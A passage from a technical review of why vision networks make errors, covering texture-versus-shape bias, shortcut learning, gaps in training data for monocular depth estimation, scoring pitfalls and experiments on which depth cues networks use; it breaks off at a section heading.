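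They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, in 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified them all correctly. A style-transfer program then repainted objects with textures from other categories, keeping the contours of the object picture while matching the local statistics of the texture picture. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

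People's answers matched the shape rather than the texture 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, and many of the images were hard to recognise.

To test whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the standard network. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. A version trained on both the original and repainted images, then fine-tuned on the originals, classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

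The original ImageNet photographs permit a shortcut because a network can recognize the objects in many of them without relating one part of an object to another. A network that can see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the original photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones when it was trained on those.

### What the re-tests found

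In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that the cue-conflict images measure reliance on texture. They find three faults in the design. The borrowed textures still contain colours and bits of contour. The textures also fill the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

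Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the photographs with an edge-preserving filter to reduce texture, or turned them grey to remove colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and three networks kept after each change. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures to captions.

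| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the basic network relies mainly on local shape. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The network evidently needs structures between those two sizes, perhaps a wheel or a face, but doesn't need the overall arrangement of the picture.

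The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, however, because the filter leaves about half of the texture while the fine shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape, by Burgert and colleagues' own measures. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges. The comparison with people is more reliable because both saw the same pictures. Without texture, the basic network lost 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. So the experiment undermines the claim that texture dominates, but texture may still matter more to these networks than to people.

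In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise the cues in the older cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants agreed with each other at 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and records how highly the network ranks the right category. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new test, which is no preference. But the new test takes its shapes from categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and its textures from categories such as strawberries. It measures how well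 a network can use each cue, but doesn't show which cue the network follows when the two conflict.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair use the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both, so ignoring texture does not help. Training on restyled images greatly raised the older shape-bias score but barely changed this one. A network trained this way may have learned to ignore texture without getting much better at seeing how parts fit together.

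Several large recent models do much better. On the anagrams, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%. SigLIP, which has a similar design and ImageNet accuracy but was trained on captioned images, scored 77.8%, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, scored 61.1%. The best of the 86 models came close to the human score. Kim and colleagues found that all six versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) that they tested favoured shape, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative (2026)* describes generative models as much more shape-biased than traditional CNNs on the original cue-conflict images. Texture bias is therefore a poor description of vision networks in general.

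Training data also affects which cues a network relies on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial photographs, it relied far more on texture, and on several kinds of medical image it relied on colour. This fits the shortcut account better than the idea that CNNs have a fixed bias towards texture, but it does not show that the cues are shortcuts, since texture may be a good way to recognise a field from the air.

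### From object names to depth and paint

The account should carry over to depth, because a depth collection holds constant many things that vary in the world. KITTI's street scenes, for example, come from a camera mounted on a car, so its height and lens hardly change. Suppose a camera looks horizontally over flat ground from height H, with a focal length of f pixels. A point on the ground that appears v pixels below the horizon is then at depth

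Z = fH / v

With a focal length f of 700 pixels and a camera height H of 1.5 metres, a point on the ground that appears 50 pixels below the horizon is 21 metres away. A network trained only on images from this camera can learn Z = 1050 / v, where Z is the distance in metres and v is the number of pixels below the horizon, without any information about the camera's height or lens. If the camera is mounted 3 metres up on a lorry, a point at the same position in the image is 42 metres away, but the rule still gives 21. Doubling the focal length at the original height causes the same error.

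Depth networks learn by regression, which weakens one reason to expect shortcuts. A classifier can stop improving once it names the object correctly, but a squared error keeps penalising a rough estimate of distance, so learning a second cue can still reduce the error. The risk of a shortcut is greatest when an easy cue predicts distance almost perfectly within the dataset, as the position of the ground does for a fixed camera.

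Room type can have a similar effect. If most training rooms are about four metres deep, a network that always puts the back wall at four metres will seldom be far wrong on such rooms, but it will misjudge the depth of a corridor. For reflectance, a network trained on rooms with soft lighting could learn the Retinex rule that every sharp step in brightness marks a change in paint. Outdoors, it would then mistake the sharp-edged shadows cast by the sun for dark paint.

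The usual scoring can hide such errors. The ground rule makes inverse depth proportional to v. Raising the camera changes the multiplier, and tilting it slightly adds an offset if the network uses the image row rather than the position relative to the horizon. Scale-and-shift alignment in inverse depth removes both errors. A more revealing test changes the cue for a single object. Experiments on depth networks have done this, for instance by moving a car up the image without shrinking it.

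### Predictions of the shortcut account

If a shortcut causes an error, changing the cue it relies on should shift the network's answer in a predictable direction, even when the rest of the image still indicates the correct answer. Shortcut errors need not cancel each other as errors from ambiguity do. For example, a network that equates dark pixels with dark paint may misjudge the paint even if it estimates the lighting correctly.

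Networks should also fail on pictures that people find easy. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests based on 30 findings from psychology, cites evidence that people recognise line drawings the first time they see any, whereas networks do poorly until trained on them. Shortcuts can also help networks with pictures that people find hard. Mirroring the top part of a silhouette makes the object much harder for people to recognise but hardly affects typical networks, presumably because the local features are still there.

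Finally, models trained on the same data should share errors, because they can all learn the same easy cues from it. But Geirhos and colleagues also list architecture, loss function and optimisation as influences on what a network learns, and the two versions of ResNet-50 in the table above kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy on the same shuffled pictures. Shared data should therefore produce shared errors most reliably when the training methods are also alike. If errors cluster by training data even across different designs, that would strongly support the account.

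### Naming a shortcut before it fails

One objection to this definition is that "shortcut" is only a name for whatever cue turned out to fail. Every rule fails under some conditions. People misjudge the Ames room, for example, because they rely on a rule that works in almost every other room. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also recommend tests on which most current models struggle, and advise researchers never to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain the result. These precautions are sensible, but they make evidence for shortcuts easier to find than evidence against them.

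Hermann and colleagues fix the predictivity and availability of each cue in advance, calculate how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the suspected shortcut, and subtract this from the network's reliance. A positive difference means that the network uses the cue more than the training data justifies. They found that a network relied too heavily on the background in photographs of birds, where the background usually, but not always, matched the species. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on the mismatched pictures.

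In a comparable test for depth, researchers would specify the cue before looking at the errors and measure how well it predicts distance in the training images. They would then vary only that cue in rendered scenes and compare the network's errors with the predicted ones. They would also train a second network on images in which the cue varies independently of distance. If that network made the same errors, the shortcut explanation would be wrong.

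If the car camera's height and lens never change across a collection, a ground point's position in the image is an excellent guide to its distance, and an optimal system would use it. The network therefore does not rely on this rule excessively under Hermann and colleagues' stricter definition. The rule is still a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because it fails on the lorry. On the stricter view, the error comes less from how the network learned than from the lack of other camera heights and lenses in the collection.

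## Gaps in training data as the source of error

According to the third explanation, networks make errors because training examples are missing or wrong, and these errors shrink as the examples improve. For the car camera, the obvious remedy is to add pictures taken from lorries, bicycles and drones.

Missing training examples and wrongly labelled ones cause different errors. A network trained without images from tilted cameras has to extrapolate when given such an image. If the training data labels thousands of windows with the distance to the garden behind them, the network learns to predict that distance instead of the distance to the glass.

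The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the data and left the network alone.

### Mixing collections

Researchers mostly trained and tested early depth networks on a single dataset, such as NYU (indoor rooms) or KITTI (streets). Training on many datasets together should fill the gaps in each. Ranftl and colleagues used a loss that ignores the scale and offset of each depth map, so they could mix datasets with different units and test their network, MiDaS, on datasets it had never trained on.

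Changing the height of the car camera alters only the multiplier in its rule, so under this loss one rule works for both cars and lorries. If the camera rolls to one side, however, the distance of the ground depends on the pixel's column as well as its row. No multiplier or offset corrects for that, so the training mixture has to include pictures from rolled cameras.

### Wrong labels and rendered images

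By 2024, some networks were being trained on as many as 16 million labelled photographs. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) examined the labels in *Depth Anything V2* and found that depths for glass and moving objects can be wrong or missing. Stereo matching also fails on blank walls and repeating patterns, and the labels blur thin objects such as chair legs and leaves. Networks trained on these labels make similar mistakes.

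Rendered images avoid the problem because the software records where every surface is, including glass. But they have other gaps, because their colours are too clean, their rooms are too tidy, and the collections that Yang and colleagues used contain few people and little variety in the sky. The group's largest network, trained only on rendered images, put clouds too close and gave one person's head a depth that did not fit the body.

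Their solution has three steps:

1. Train a large "teacher" network on 595,000 rendered images.
2. Have the teacher estimate depth for 62 million unlabelled photographs.
3. Train smaller networks on these estimates, leaving out the tenth of each picture where the loss is highest.

The table shows the effect on the smallest network. The last column comes from Yang and colleagues' own test, in which the network must pick the nearer of two points in a photograph.

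| Training data | AbsRel, rooms (NYU) | AbsRel, streets (KITTI) | Nearer point correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered images only | 0.084 | 0.104 | 89.8% |
| Rendered images and photographs | 0.054 | 0.085 | 94.1% |
| Photographs only, labelled by the teacher | 0.053 | 0.078 | 95.3% |

In a 2024 competition on transparent surfaces, the model trained with the full recipe reached a δ1 of 83.6%, compared with 53.5% for the previous version and 25.9% for MiDaS.

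To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the same collection of photographs, once with the original depth labels and once with the teacher's. With the teacher's labels, the absolute relative error (AbsRel) fell from 0.074 to 0.062 on rooms and from 0.122 to 0.099 on streets. Since the photographs were the same, the better labels must account for the gain. This is the strongest single result in favour of the view that gaps in training data cause the errors.

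Other results from the same work are harder to explain by gaps in training data. The small networks improved on skies and people even though their labels came from a teacher with gaps in those places. Perhaps the teacher gets most skies right, and leaving out the worst tenth of each picture removes many of its mistakes.

Whether the training scenes resemble the test scenes also doesn't seem to matter much. A network trained only on Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered imitation of KITTI's streets, had an AbsRel of 0.102 on the real KITTI, while one trained only on Hypersim's indoor scenes had a lower error of 0.086. Hypersim has three times as many images in this comparison and far more scenes, so variety may matter more than subject. When Yang and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but drew the photographs from eight sources instead of one, the error on NYU's rooms fell from 0.073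 to 0.054, though it rose very slightly on two other test sets.

These networks start from weights learned on other tasks, and the data used for that earlier training may also affect their errors. The choice of starting weights matters a great deal. After depth training on identical rendered images, a network that started from DINOv2 had an AbsRel of 0.048 on rooms, while one of similar size that started from SynCLR, another general-purpose vision network, had 0.344. The 142 million carefully selected pictures used to train DINOv2 may explain the difference, but the comparison does not establish this because DINOv2 and SynCLR also learned by different methods.

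### Image generators as depth estimators

If a network can learn most of what it needs from pictures without depth labels, an image generator that has learned to produce realistic scenes should need very few depth examples. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Nano Banana Pro in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They continued training it on its usual data, mixed in a small share of vision tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. All the depth examples came from computer-rendered scenes.

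The model draws its depth map as a coloured picture, and a program converts the colours back to metres. First, the distance d in metres becomes a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

The number then sets a position on a path along the edges of the colour cube, from black to white. One metre maps to 0.17, ten metres to 0.75 and a hundred metres to 0.99. The first metre therefore takes up 17% of the path, and everything beyond a hundred metres takes up less than 1%.

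Vision Banana averaged a δ1 of 88.2% on six public test sets, compared with 82.3% for UniK3D, the best specialist that covered all six. On the four sets with results for Depth Anything 3, it averaged 92.9%, compared with 91.8% for that model. Indoors, Vision Banana's surface normals were off by an average of 15.5 degrees, about a degree less than the best specialist's. These are the developers' own measurements.

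The result fits the explanation that gaps in training data cause the errors well, because the generator had presumably been trained on far more kinds of scene than any depth collection contains. It fits equally well with the explanation that learning to draw whole scenes may teach a network more about space than learning to name objects, whatever pictures are used for training. Gabeur and colleagues did not compare generators trained on different pictures, which would help to separate the two explanations. They kept the training images of the test collections out of the added vision tasks, but the generator may already have been trained on some of those images.

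On nuScenes, a collection of street scenes, Vision Banana reached a δ1 of only 64.3%, compared with 84.0% for UniK3D. A lack of street scenes in its training data cannot fully explain the low score, because it reached 91.5% on KITTI, which also consists of street scenes.

Not every generator makes a good depth network. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a network built on a video generator ranked 24th of 39 on single images, although it was the best of the dedicated video models on video.

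### Old models on new scenes

The most direct way to look for gaps is to photograph scenes that no model can have trained on. Chen and colleagues did this for SpatialArena, a comparison of 52 models published in November 2026. Besides 23 public datasets, it uses 30 scenes, 13 indoor and 17 outdoor, that they recorded with a handheld scanner and three cameras. The scenes include museum halls, a stairwell, an underground platform and markets.

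Progress on the public sets has nearly stopped. The best AbsRel for single images fell only from 5.5% to 4.9% in two years. Errors on the new captures are three to four times as high. The table covers the 37 models that completed both parts of the single-image test. It leaves out one public collection on which several models had trained, and its best AbsRel on the public sets is lower, at 4.0%.

| | Public test sets | New captures |
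|---|---|---|
| Best AbsRel | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Median AbsRel | 6.8% | 23.0% |
| Best share of pixels within a factor of 1.03 | 67.6% | 35.9% |
| Median share within a factor of 1.03 | 51.7% | 25.3% |

Errors in the new ground truth cannot explain the drop, since it agrees with the laser measurements to within 3.6% on average.

One cause of error is the range of distances within an image. In a typical new image, the far parts of the scene are ten times as distant as the near parts, compared with 2 to 4.4 times in the public datasets that Chen and colleagues measured. They examined ten models and found the smallest errors between one and five metres. Beyond 20 metres, all ten placed surfaces too close. For a surface 30 metres away, the average error corresponds to an estimate of about 25 metres from the most accurate model at that distance and about 11 from the least accurate. Scale-and-shift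 alignment cannot correct this compression because it affects only the far end.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the training data. Its dense depth measurements come either from rooms a few metres deep or from car-mounted scanners with a limited range, so few training pictures would show both a nearby wall and a distant façade. This explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain a model to test it.

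Some failures are less clearly linked to the training data. On a close-up video of a nearly flat museum surface, every model failed to some degree, with an AbsRel between 0.117 and 0.375. Two of the three models that did best on public videos were among the least accurate on this one. Such close-ups may be rare in training data, but ambiguity is at least as good an explanation, because the view contains no horizon, floor or familiar object and so gives little indication of distance.

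Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose language models that accept images, returned nearly flat depth for another scene, a library corridor, with an AbsRel of about 0.4. Chen and colleagues asked them for depth at only 16 by 16 points per picture, but that is enough to show that a corridor recedes. The developers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot check it for gaps. Pictures of corridors are common, so the data is more likely to be short of depth measurements than of corridors.

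Chen and colleagues sort the failures they saw into fifteen kinds, in three groups, and propose a remedy for each. Several kinds concern other tasks in the comparison, such as tracking a camera over a long walk.

| Group | Failures | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| No usable output | Running out of memory; too many input frames; results for only part of a recording; the same depth everywhere; a few points far off | Lower memory use, estimates of confidence, stricter scoring |
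| Poor results on unfamiliar material | Large outdoor scenes; compressed distances; drift over long walks; results that get worse when the model receives true camera or depth data; unusual viewpoints | Different training data, except for drift, which needs correction over the whole path |
| Usable but imprecise output | Thin structures; far regions; objects with little texture; stray fragments; coarse depth from language models | Higher resolution, losses that emphasise edges, a wider depth range, better output formats |

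Different training data would fix at most five of the fifteen problems, four of them in the middle group. More photographs will not help when a program runs out of memory, for example.

Researchers disagree about why thin structures cause errors. Leaves and railings raised the error of every specialist single-image model by a factor of 2.5 to 4.6 on one public dataset, and Chen and colleagues blame low resolution and unsuitable losses. Yang and colleagues blame coarse labels. They found that adding one real collection to the rendered training data blurred fine detail, even though it made up only 5% of the total. But they also got sharper maps from an already trained network by giving it larger images. A loss that emphasises edges helped them with rendered images but hardly at all with real ones, presumably because coarse labels contain no fine edges to learn from. Labels, resolution and loss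 all seem to matter, so better data alone would probably leave some of the error.

### Changes of camera, weather and light

The new captures come close to a controlled test of the camera's effect, because the scanner's three cameras recorded the same scenes. The front camera stayed nearly upright, while the two side cameras pointed up and sideways, with a median roll of 50 degrees. For three leading models, the error on the side cameras was a little over twice the error on the front camera, and it was higher on the side cameras in at least 18 of the 19 scenes.

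The error also grew with the angle. MoGe-3, the best of the single-image specialists, had an AbsRel of 9.8% when the camera rolled by less than 15 degrees and 23.5% when it rolled by more than 60. VGGT-Ω, which led on the new captures and can also combine many views, had an AbsRel of 8.4% with the camera upright, less than twice its error on the public sets, and 16.8% at the steepest angles. Much of the apparent difficulty of the new scenes therefore comes from how the cameras were oriented.

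Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned from upright training photographs to expect the ground at the bottom of the picture and the sky at the top. This expectation is a shortcut, and it also reflects a gap in the training data, which contain hardly any rolled pictures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the side cameras also captured more sky and more façades, which contributes to the difference. Rotating a single photograph would avoid this by keeping the scene the same, as experiments on depth cues have done when altering the camera's pitch.

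The evidence on weather, night and damaged images is much weaker. The two-point test by Yang and colleagues includes a category combining fog, darkness, rain, snow, blur and overexposure. Training on photographs instead of rendered images raised the smallest network's score in this category from 90.6% to 95.7%. Its score on ordinary outdoor pictures rose by about as much, from 87.8% to 93.0%, so the photographs did not close a gap specific to these difficult conditions.

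Both networks in that comparison also did better on the bad-weather pictures than on ordinary outdoor ones. Fog itself is unlikely to have helped, because the categories use different photographs and points, people could skip pairs they found ambiguous, and the task is only to pick the nearer point. A controlled test would photograph one street with a fixed camera in clear weather, in fog and at night. If a network made errors only in the fog, and training on foggy pictures removed them, this would establish that the errors came from a gap in the training data.

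### How measurement creates and hides gaps

A network can seem to have a gap in its training data because of how it is scored, for instance if an evaluator aligns its inverse depth (also called disparity) as if it were depth. Suppose a network predicts inverse depth perfectly, giving 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for points at 2, 4 and 8 metres. Fitting these values to the true inverse depth gives zero error. Fitting them to depth by least squares gives a multiplier of about −14.9, an offset of 9 and a nonzero error.

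| True depth (m) | Network output | Depth after the wrong fit (m) | Error ÷ true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.29 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 7.14 | 0.11 |

The absolute relative error (AbsRel) is 0.21 even though the network made no mistake. Chen and colleagues found that fitting in the wrong space nearly tripled the error of one real disparity network.

The fitting method also affects the measured error. Least squares gives great weight to a few very wrong pixels, for instance at the edges of objects, and these can shift the whole map. Chen and colleagues used a fit that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. On the same VGGT-Ω predictions, AbsRel was 6.6% with their fit and 10.4% with least squares, a difference several times the gain on public test sets over two years.

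Faulty test labels can hide an improvement. In the NYU collection, the measured depth of mirrors and thin objects is sometimes wrong, so a network can be penalized for predicting it correctly. Depth Anything V2 scored slightly worse there than its predecessor (0.045 against 0.043 for versions of the same size), despite much better results on glass. Yang and colleagues, who developed the model, have an interest in this explanation, but the results of the competition on transparent surfaces support it.

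Some scores would barely reflect certain gaps in training data. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* describes an experiment that distorted correct depth maps of 95 rendered scenes and recorded how much each score changed. All the widely used scores were far less sensitive than human judges to bumps in smooth surfaces. Rippled training labels could therefore spoil a network's surfaces with little effect on its published results.

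Leakage, the presence of test scenes in the training data, also hides gaps. A network may do well on a room it trained on even if it can't handle rooms in general. Chen and colleagues looked for each test collection in the models' papers, settings and training code, so they could find only the training data that developers had disclosed. Six models had trained on the part of the Spring collection that supplied the test images, and many had trained on ScanNet++ scenes that might include the test scenes. The researchers left both collections out of the ranking.

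Leakage could also make the public sets look too easy, and so make the new captures look harder than they are. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because it would not explain why the error on the new captures doubles from one camera to another in the same place.

### Predictions of the data account

If missing or wrong training examples cause the errors, adding correct examples of a condition should reduce errors in that condition, and every class of error should fall steadily as coverage grows. If the cause is instead ambiguity in the image, errors should level off above zero however many examples the network is trained on. If the network relies on a shortcut, adding more pictures of the usual kind should not help, but adding a modest number that break the correlation behind the shortcut should reduce the errors.

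Scores on transparent surfaces rose sharply with better labels, but the single-image specialists have hardly improved. Their best AbsRel, averaged over the public sets and the new captures, fell from 12.3% in 2024 to 11.6% in 2026.

The main objection is that some errors will persist however large the training set. Suppose the room and the dollhouse produce identical pictures, but the back wall is 4 metres away in the room and 33 centimetres away in the dollhouse. If nine in ten such training pictures show rooms, a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, 3.63 metres, which is wrong for both. Adding pictures of dollhouses lowers the average and makes the network worse on rooms.

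A defender can accept this for overall size and still argue that most other errors come from gaps. All ten models compress long distances, for example, but they may all have trained on data with the same limits, so their agreement does not show that the error would persist with better data. The weakness of this reply is that any remaining error can be attributed to examples nobody has collected yet.

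Researchers can test whether gaps in training data cause an error only if they name the missing examples in advance, add them and measure again. This would be easy for rolled cameras, because rotating a training photograph and its depth map together gives a correct new example. If a network trained on such pictures still made twice as many errors on the side cameras as on the front one, missing camera angles could not explain the difference.

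## Which depth cues networks use

Rolling a camera disturbs only some of the depth cues in a photograph. It moves the ground away from the bottom of the frame, but near objects still cover far ones, and parallel lines still converge. A network's accuracy on rolled pictures therefore depends on which cues it uses.

Psychologists call the image features that indicate distance depth cues. If a network relies on cues that hold in any photograph, most of its remaining errors should come from ambiguity. If it relies on a cue that holds only when the camera is mounted a certain way, its errors more likely come from a shortcut or a gap in the training data.

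### The cues in a single picture

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) ran the founding experiment on which depth cues networks use, in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* They began with eight cues from research on human vision. The last column of the table gives conditions in which each cue misleads or is missing.

| Cue | How it indicates depth | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the picture | Objects on the ground appear higher, and closer to the horizon, the farther away they are | The object is off the ground, or the camera tilts and the viewer doesn't allow for it |
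| Apparent size | The same object looks smaller from farther away | The object's real size is unknown or unusual |
| Occlusion | A nearer object covers part of a farther one | Nothing overlaps; it gives only the order, not the distance |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge with distance | The scene has no parallel lines |
| Texture gradient | A surface's pattern looks finer farther away | The surface is plain or its pattern uneven |
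| Shading | Brightness changes with surface orientation | Paint or uneven light causes the change |
| Focus blur | Objects in front of or behind the focal plane look blurred | The whole picture is sharp |
| Haze | Very distant objects lose contrast and turn bluish | Everything is within a few hundred metres |

Van Dijk and de Croon expected only the first two to matter much for judging the distance of cars in KITTI's street scenes, because the images are too coarse to show texture and blur well and the distances are too short for haze to help.

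### Cars pasted into street scenes

In ordinary photographs, a more distant car appears both higher in the picture and smaller, so its position and size indicate the same depth. To separate these cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in other KITTI images, at one to three times their original distance. Both position and size changed with distance in a control set, only position changed in a second set, and only size changed in a third. They fed the pictures to four networks (MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner) and read the estimated depth from a flat patch on the front or rear of the car.

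Each cue has its own formula. The ground rule from the car-camera example is Z = fH / v, with v now measured from the horizon to the point where the object meets the ground. The size rule is

Z = fB / b

where B is the object's real height and b its height in pixels. The table applies both rules to a car 1.5 metres tall, using the earlier camera, with a focal length f of 700 pixels and a height H of 1.5 metres. The distances are illustrative, but the last column gives the experimental result.

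| Pasted car | Pixels below horizon | Height in pixels | Ground rule | Size rule | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 21 m | 21 m | – |
| Position and size changed | 25 | 25 | 42 m | 42 m | Three of four tracked the true distance; LKVOLearner overestimated it |
| Only position changed | 25 | 50 | 42 m | 21 m | All roughly followed the ground rule |
| Only size changed | 50 | 25 | 21 m | 42 m | None changed its estimate |

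Size had some effect on the networks' estimates. When only the car's position changed, three networks overestimated the distance, Semodepth underestimated it, and MonoDepth's estimates became more scattered. But making the car smaller without moving it never led any of the four networks to estimate a greater distance. By contrast, van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes affected people's judgements of their distance, even though the observers didn't know the cubes' real size and had other cues.

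The networks' depth estimate for the shrunken car is not obviously wrong. With its wheels 50 pixels below the horizon, a full-sized car 42 metres away would have to stand 1.5 metres beneath the road, whereas a half-sized car at 21 metres would only be unusual. The experiment shows which cue dominates, but that cue causes errors only when its assumptions fail.

The four networks all learned from car-mounted cameras, but by different methods: one from stereo pairs, two from video and one partly from measured depth. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for a shortcut. However, all four are convolutional networks, which handle a shifted object more easily than a rescaled one, so Van Dijk and de Croon could not tell whether the behaviour came from this design or from the lack of variety in the training images. They did not retrain a network on more varied images, which would have helped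 to decide.

### When the camera tilts or the object leaves the ground

The ground rule uses the distance in the image from the object to the horizon. A network that has learned only which image row corresponds to which distance will misjudge depth when the camera tilts. If the car brakes and its nose dips by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 12 pixels (700 × tan 1°, where 700 is the focal length in pixels), and a network that assumes a fixed horizon places every object too far away.

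| True distance | Pixels below true horizon | Estimate with a fixed horizon | Estimate if the network corrects for 60% of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 m | 100 | 12.0 m | 11.0 m |
| 21 m | 50 | 27.8 m | 23.3 m |
| 42 m | 25 | 82 m | 52 m |

Because the rule divides by v, a one-pixel error in v changes the estimate by about Z² / (fH), so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

Van Dijk and de Croon obtained the 60% in the last column by comparing the horizon in MonoDepth's output with the true horizon from the laser scanner in 1,892 images. They located MonoDepth's horizon by fitting a line to the road surface and extending it to infinite distance. When the true horizon shifted by 10 pixels, MonoDepth's shifted by only 6 on average.

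The natural shifts were small, so van Dijk and de Croon also cropped images at different heights to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees either way. All four networks registered the change but underestimated it. An earlier version of the paper gives a figure of 71% for MonoDepth in this test. The estimated distances of cars also changed with the crop, although their distance from the horizon in the picture had not. When tilted regions were cropped to imitate a camera rolled by up to 10 degrees, every network similarly underestimated the slope of the road in the picture.

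Objects off the ground cause a different error. If the lowest point of an object is at height g above the road, it appears f(H − g) / Z pixels below the horizon, and the ground rule gives

estimate = Z × H / (H − g)

For a load that sticks out of the back of a lorry 0.75 metres above the road, the estimate is twice the true distance. As the load's height g approaches the height of the camera, the estimate goes to infinity. Correcting for tilt doesn't help, because the error comes from assuming that the load touches the road, not from a misplaced horizon. A network has to recognise that the load is off the ground, for example from a gap between it and its shadow.

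### A fridge, a dog and a missing shadow

When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, MonoDepth's output showed flat road where they stood. Yet judging an object's depth from where it meets the ground doesn't require recognizing the object, so this cue should work for anything that stands on the road.

Unfamiliar colours had little effect on MonoDepth's accuracy. Its absolute relative error (AbsRel) rose from 0.124 to 0.130 in grey pictures and to 0.128 in pictures with false colours. Replacing each object with the average colour of its class, which removes the texture, raised the error to 0.244. The network also detected pasted triangles, despite their unfamiliar shape, and placed them in depth according to their lowest point.

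Removing parts of a car from the image gave better evidence of which parts the network relies on. The network still detected the car when the whole interior of its shape was cut out, but without the bottom edge it detected only two thin objects where the sides had been. Van Dijk and de Croon then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge across 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly.

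Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath. When van Dijk and de Croon painted one under a fridge and a dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge reached only as high as the gap between its doors. This is the clearest shortcut in the study, because the fridge blocks the road with or without a shadow. It is also plainly visible in the image, so ambiguity can't explain why it was missing from the depth map. The training data could explain it, if they contained too few obstacles without dark undersides. But the tests were run only on MonoDepth, and some of them used only a handful of pictures.

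### How many pixels a network needs

Pasting objects requires a researcher to guess the cue in advance. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, instead searched for the smallest set of pixels from which a depth network can reproduce its own depth map. They kept the depth network fixed and trained a second network to produce a mask, which blanks out part of the picture. The loss for the second network has two parts:

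difference between the two depth maps + λ × average value of the mask

The network estimates one depth map from the whole picture and another from the masked picture. A larger λ removes more pixels. The table gives results for a network based on ResNet-50 on NYU's indoor scenes, measured against the true depth.

| Share of pixels kept | Root-mean-square error (m) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.555 |
| 92% | 0.568 |
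| 75% | 0.617 |
| 59% | 0.668 |
| 36% | 0.758 |
| 22% | 0.882 |

Hu, Zhang and Okatani describe the network as similarly accurate with sparse pixels and with the whole image. That is generous, since its error is 37% higher with about a third of the pixels. Still, the network can evidently estimate the rough layout of a room without most of the picture.

The masks often kept the faint line where a bed meets the floor and dropped a sharper edge on a cabinet, so they were not simply maps of strong edges. They also kept the interiors of small objects such as chairs. Using an edge map as the mask gave worse depth. In KITTI's street scenes, the masks kept a guard rail but not the white line on the road. They always kept the region around the vanishing point, where the lines of the road converge. On a flat road, the vanishing point marks the height of the horizon, so keeping this region is consistent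 with using the ground rule but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

The method finds enough pixels to estimate depth, but these may not be all the pixels the depth network normally uses. If a guard rail and a white line give the same information, the mask can drop either. The masking network also sees the whole picture, so the outline of the mask could itself convey the shape of a chair to the depth network.

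### Six cues, twenty models

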